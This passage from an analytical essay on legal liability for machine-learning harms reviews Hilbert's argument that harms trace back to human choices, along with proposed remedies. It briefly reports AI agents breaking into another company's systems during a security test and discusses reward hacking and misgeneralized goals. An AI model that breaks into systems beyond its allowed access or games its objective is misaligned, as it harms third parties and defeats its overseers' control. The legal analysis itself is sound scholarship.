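where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would have prevented and $L$ the size of that harm. A performance figure can help to estimate $P$. Suppose a second look by a dermatologist costs €20 per borderline photograph and would prevent one death in 10,000 such cases. If a court values a life at €1 million, $P \cdot L$ is €100 and leaving out the second look was negligent. An overall accuracy of 94% wouldn't help with this, since the court needs to know about misses in borderline cases.

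Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contributed. Those best placed to prevent the harm would have to compensate victims even if nobody could prove fault. A company could then no longer use its error rate as a defence, but could use it to predict how much compensation it would owe. Strict liability doesn't give victims an explanation, however. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being liable, which means compensating victims, from being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for what one did.

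They also give a reason for some optimism. Many researchers developed methods against unfair treatment of minorities instead of writing it off as an unavoidable result of biased data. It is now much harder to claim that nothing can be done about it.

### Hilbert's argument from intention

Hilbert thinks that existing law can deal with many hands, because of the way machine learning works. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

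1. Every machine learning system has an objective that people specified before learning began.
2. People also choose the training data, the setting in which the system operates, the instructions it gets, and what to do when it causes harm.
3. People are responsible for what follows from their intentional choices, to a degree that depends on how specific the intention was and what they knew or should have known.
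4. So a court can trace any harmful output back through these choices and divide the liability among those who made them.

In support of the first premise, Hilbert goes through the main kinds of machine learning. People choose the labels and the loss for a classifier, the reward for a game-playing program, and next-token prediction for a language model. The second premise leads to five layers of choices, which for the melanoma program could look like this:

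| Layer | Choice | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Objective | To minimize the log loss | The engineers and their company |
| 1: Training | To use 16,000 photographs of moles that doctors had biopsied | The engineers and their company |
| 2: Deployment | To set a threshold and screen the general population | The company and the hospitals |
| 3: Use | To photograph a mole in poor light | A nurse |
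| 4: Duty of care | To follow up cleared patients, or not to | The hospitals and the company |

At each layer a court would ask whether the choice was this party's own, whether it caused a harm that was foreseeable, and how large a share of the responsibility goes with it. Hilbert compares a trained model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker doesn't choose how any throw comes out, but does choose the die. If five equal throws in a row would hurt someone, the maker should have warned people or designed a different die. (For an ordinary die the chance of this in five throws is about 0.08%, not the 0.01% that Hilbert gives. Among a million people who each throw five times, it would happen to about 770.)

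The argument works well for the health-care algorithm, one of Hilbert's own examples. Somebody chose cost as the target, which caused the bias, and comparing the scores with patients' illnesses would have revealed it. The argument also works for an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. According to Hilbert, OpenAI had switched off safety controls and given the agents the task of scoring well, and there was little doubt that these were OpenAI's choices.

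Hilbert also cites four American lawsuits as signs that courts are heading the same way. In one, a jury found against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube. The others offer weaker support than the article suggests. Hilbert writes that *Mobley v. Workday* held a company liable for AI that screened job applicants, but the 2024 ruling only allowed the case to proceed. In the case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". The article discloses that Hilbert has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

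### Harm from goals that nobody chose

The hardest cases for Hilbert are systems that learn a goal nobody gave them, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. If a delivery robot did something similar and ran over a pedestrian, its makers could truthfully say that no one at any layer had intended this.

Hilbert replies that it is enough for liability that people's intentional decisions made this category of result a foreseeable risk, even if no one intended the specific result. Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking result from human choices about objectives and training environments, and a developer who knows that they occur can't claim to be surprised by them.

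The reply is convincing as law, but it barely depends on the first premise. Hilbert cites a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which the manufacturer was held responsible for a foreseeable danger. A bottle has no objective function, so if foreseeability is enough to establish responsibility there, it is also enough for robots, whatever the nature of machine learning. The premise does rule out the excuse that the machine set its own aims.

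Foreseeability also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Since the experiments of 2022, any developer could foresee that an agent might learn the wrong goal, but hardly anyone could foresee that a particular robot would ignore pedestrians in yellow coats. The choice between these descriptions therefore determines whether developers are liable for nearly everything or nearly nothing. Hilbert wants courts to use the "appropriate level of generality" but gives no rule for finding it.

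Asking what else the developer could have done is more useful here. A little more variety in training greatly improved the CoinRun agents, and cropping rulers out of some photographs would be an easy way to test the melanoma program. If a developer skipped a known, easy check, a court doesn't need to decide what the system's goal was or whether anyone chose it.

Hilbert accepts that the chain of intention would break, but only if a system could replace its objective with one in no way derived from human input. No existing system can do this, and it is hard to see how any could, since whatever did the replacing would itself have come from something people built. Because almost nothing can break the chain, showing that it is intact doesn't help a court much in deciding how large anyone's share of responsibility is. Hilbert agrees that the chain can become "attenuated" but offers no way to measure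 how much.

### Four gaps that Hilbert concedes

Hilbert concedes that existing law leaves four gaps, one of which is how to divide liability among many companies. If one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells it, a victim can hardly prove what each contributed. One possible approach comes from American law on polluted sites, under which each polluter is liable for its share and has to prove that share if it wants to pay less. Another is the American vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI would spare victims from having to work out what each company contributed, but responsibility in those cases would not be traced.

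Victims of opaque systems struggle to prove their case because they normally have to show what the company should have done differently. This is close to impossible for a model with billions of parameters that only the company can inspect. Hilbert proposes that courts presume a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to prove that it took care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

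Performance figures could be valuable evidence on that last point. On KORA, a child safety benchmark, scores for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation range from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's scores rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert concludes that these differences reflect commercial choices and not technical limits. This is plausible for the drop to 77%, because OpenAI had already built a model that did better. It is less clear for GPT-4o, because a court would have to ask what was possible when it came out in 2024. A company could also fairly object if nobody had shown that the benchmark predicts harm to real children.

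Harm that develops after the sale is also hard to fit into product liability, which traditionally depends on whether the product was defective when it left the maker. A deployer may remove safeguards, or users may find new and dangerous ways to use a model. Hilbert wants clearer duties to monitor systems in use, and less liability for developers if someone else has removed their safeguards.

Finally, lawsuits take years, which is too long to protect people who are at risk now. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people, although the estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused their condition. Hilbert proposes a specialized agency, modelled partly on the FDA, that could require some high-risk systems to get approval before they reach the market. Such an agency would have to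 decide in advance which measures to accept as evidence and what scores to require. The AI Act leaves these decisions mostly to providers.
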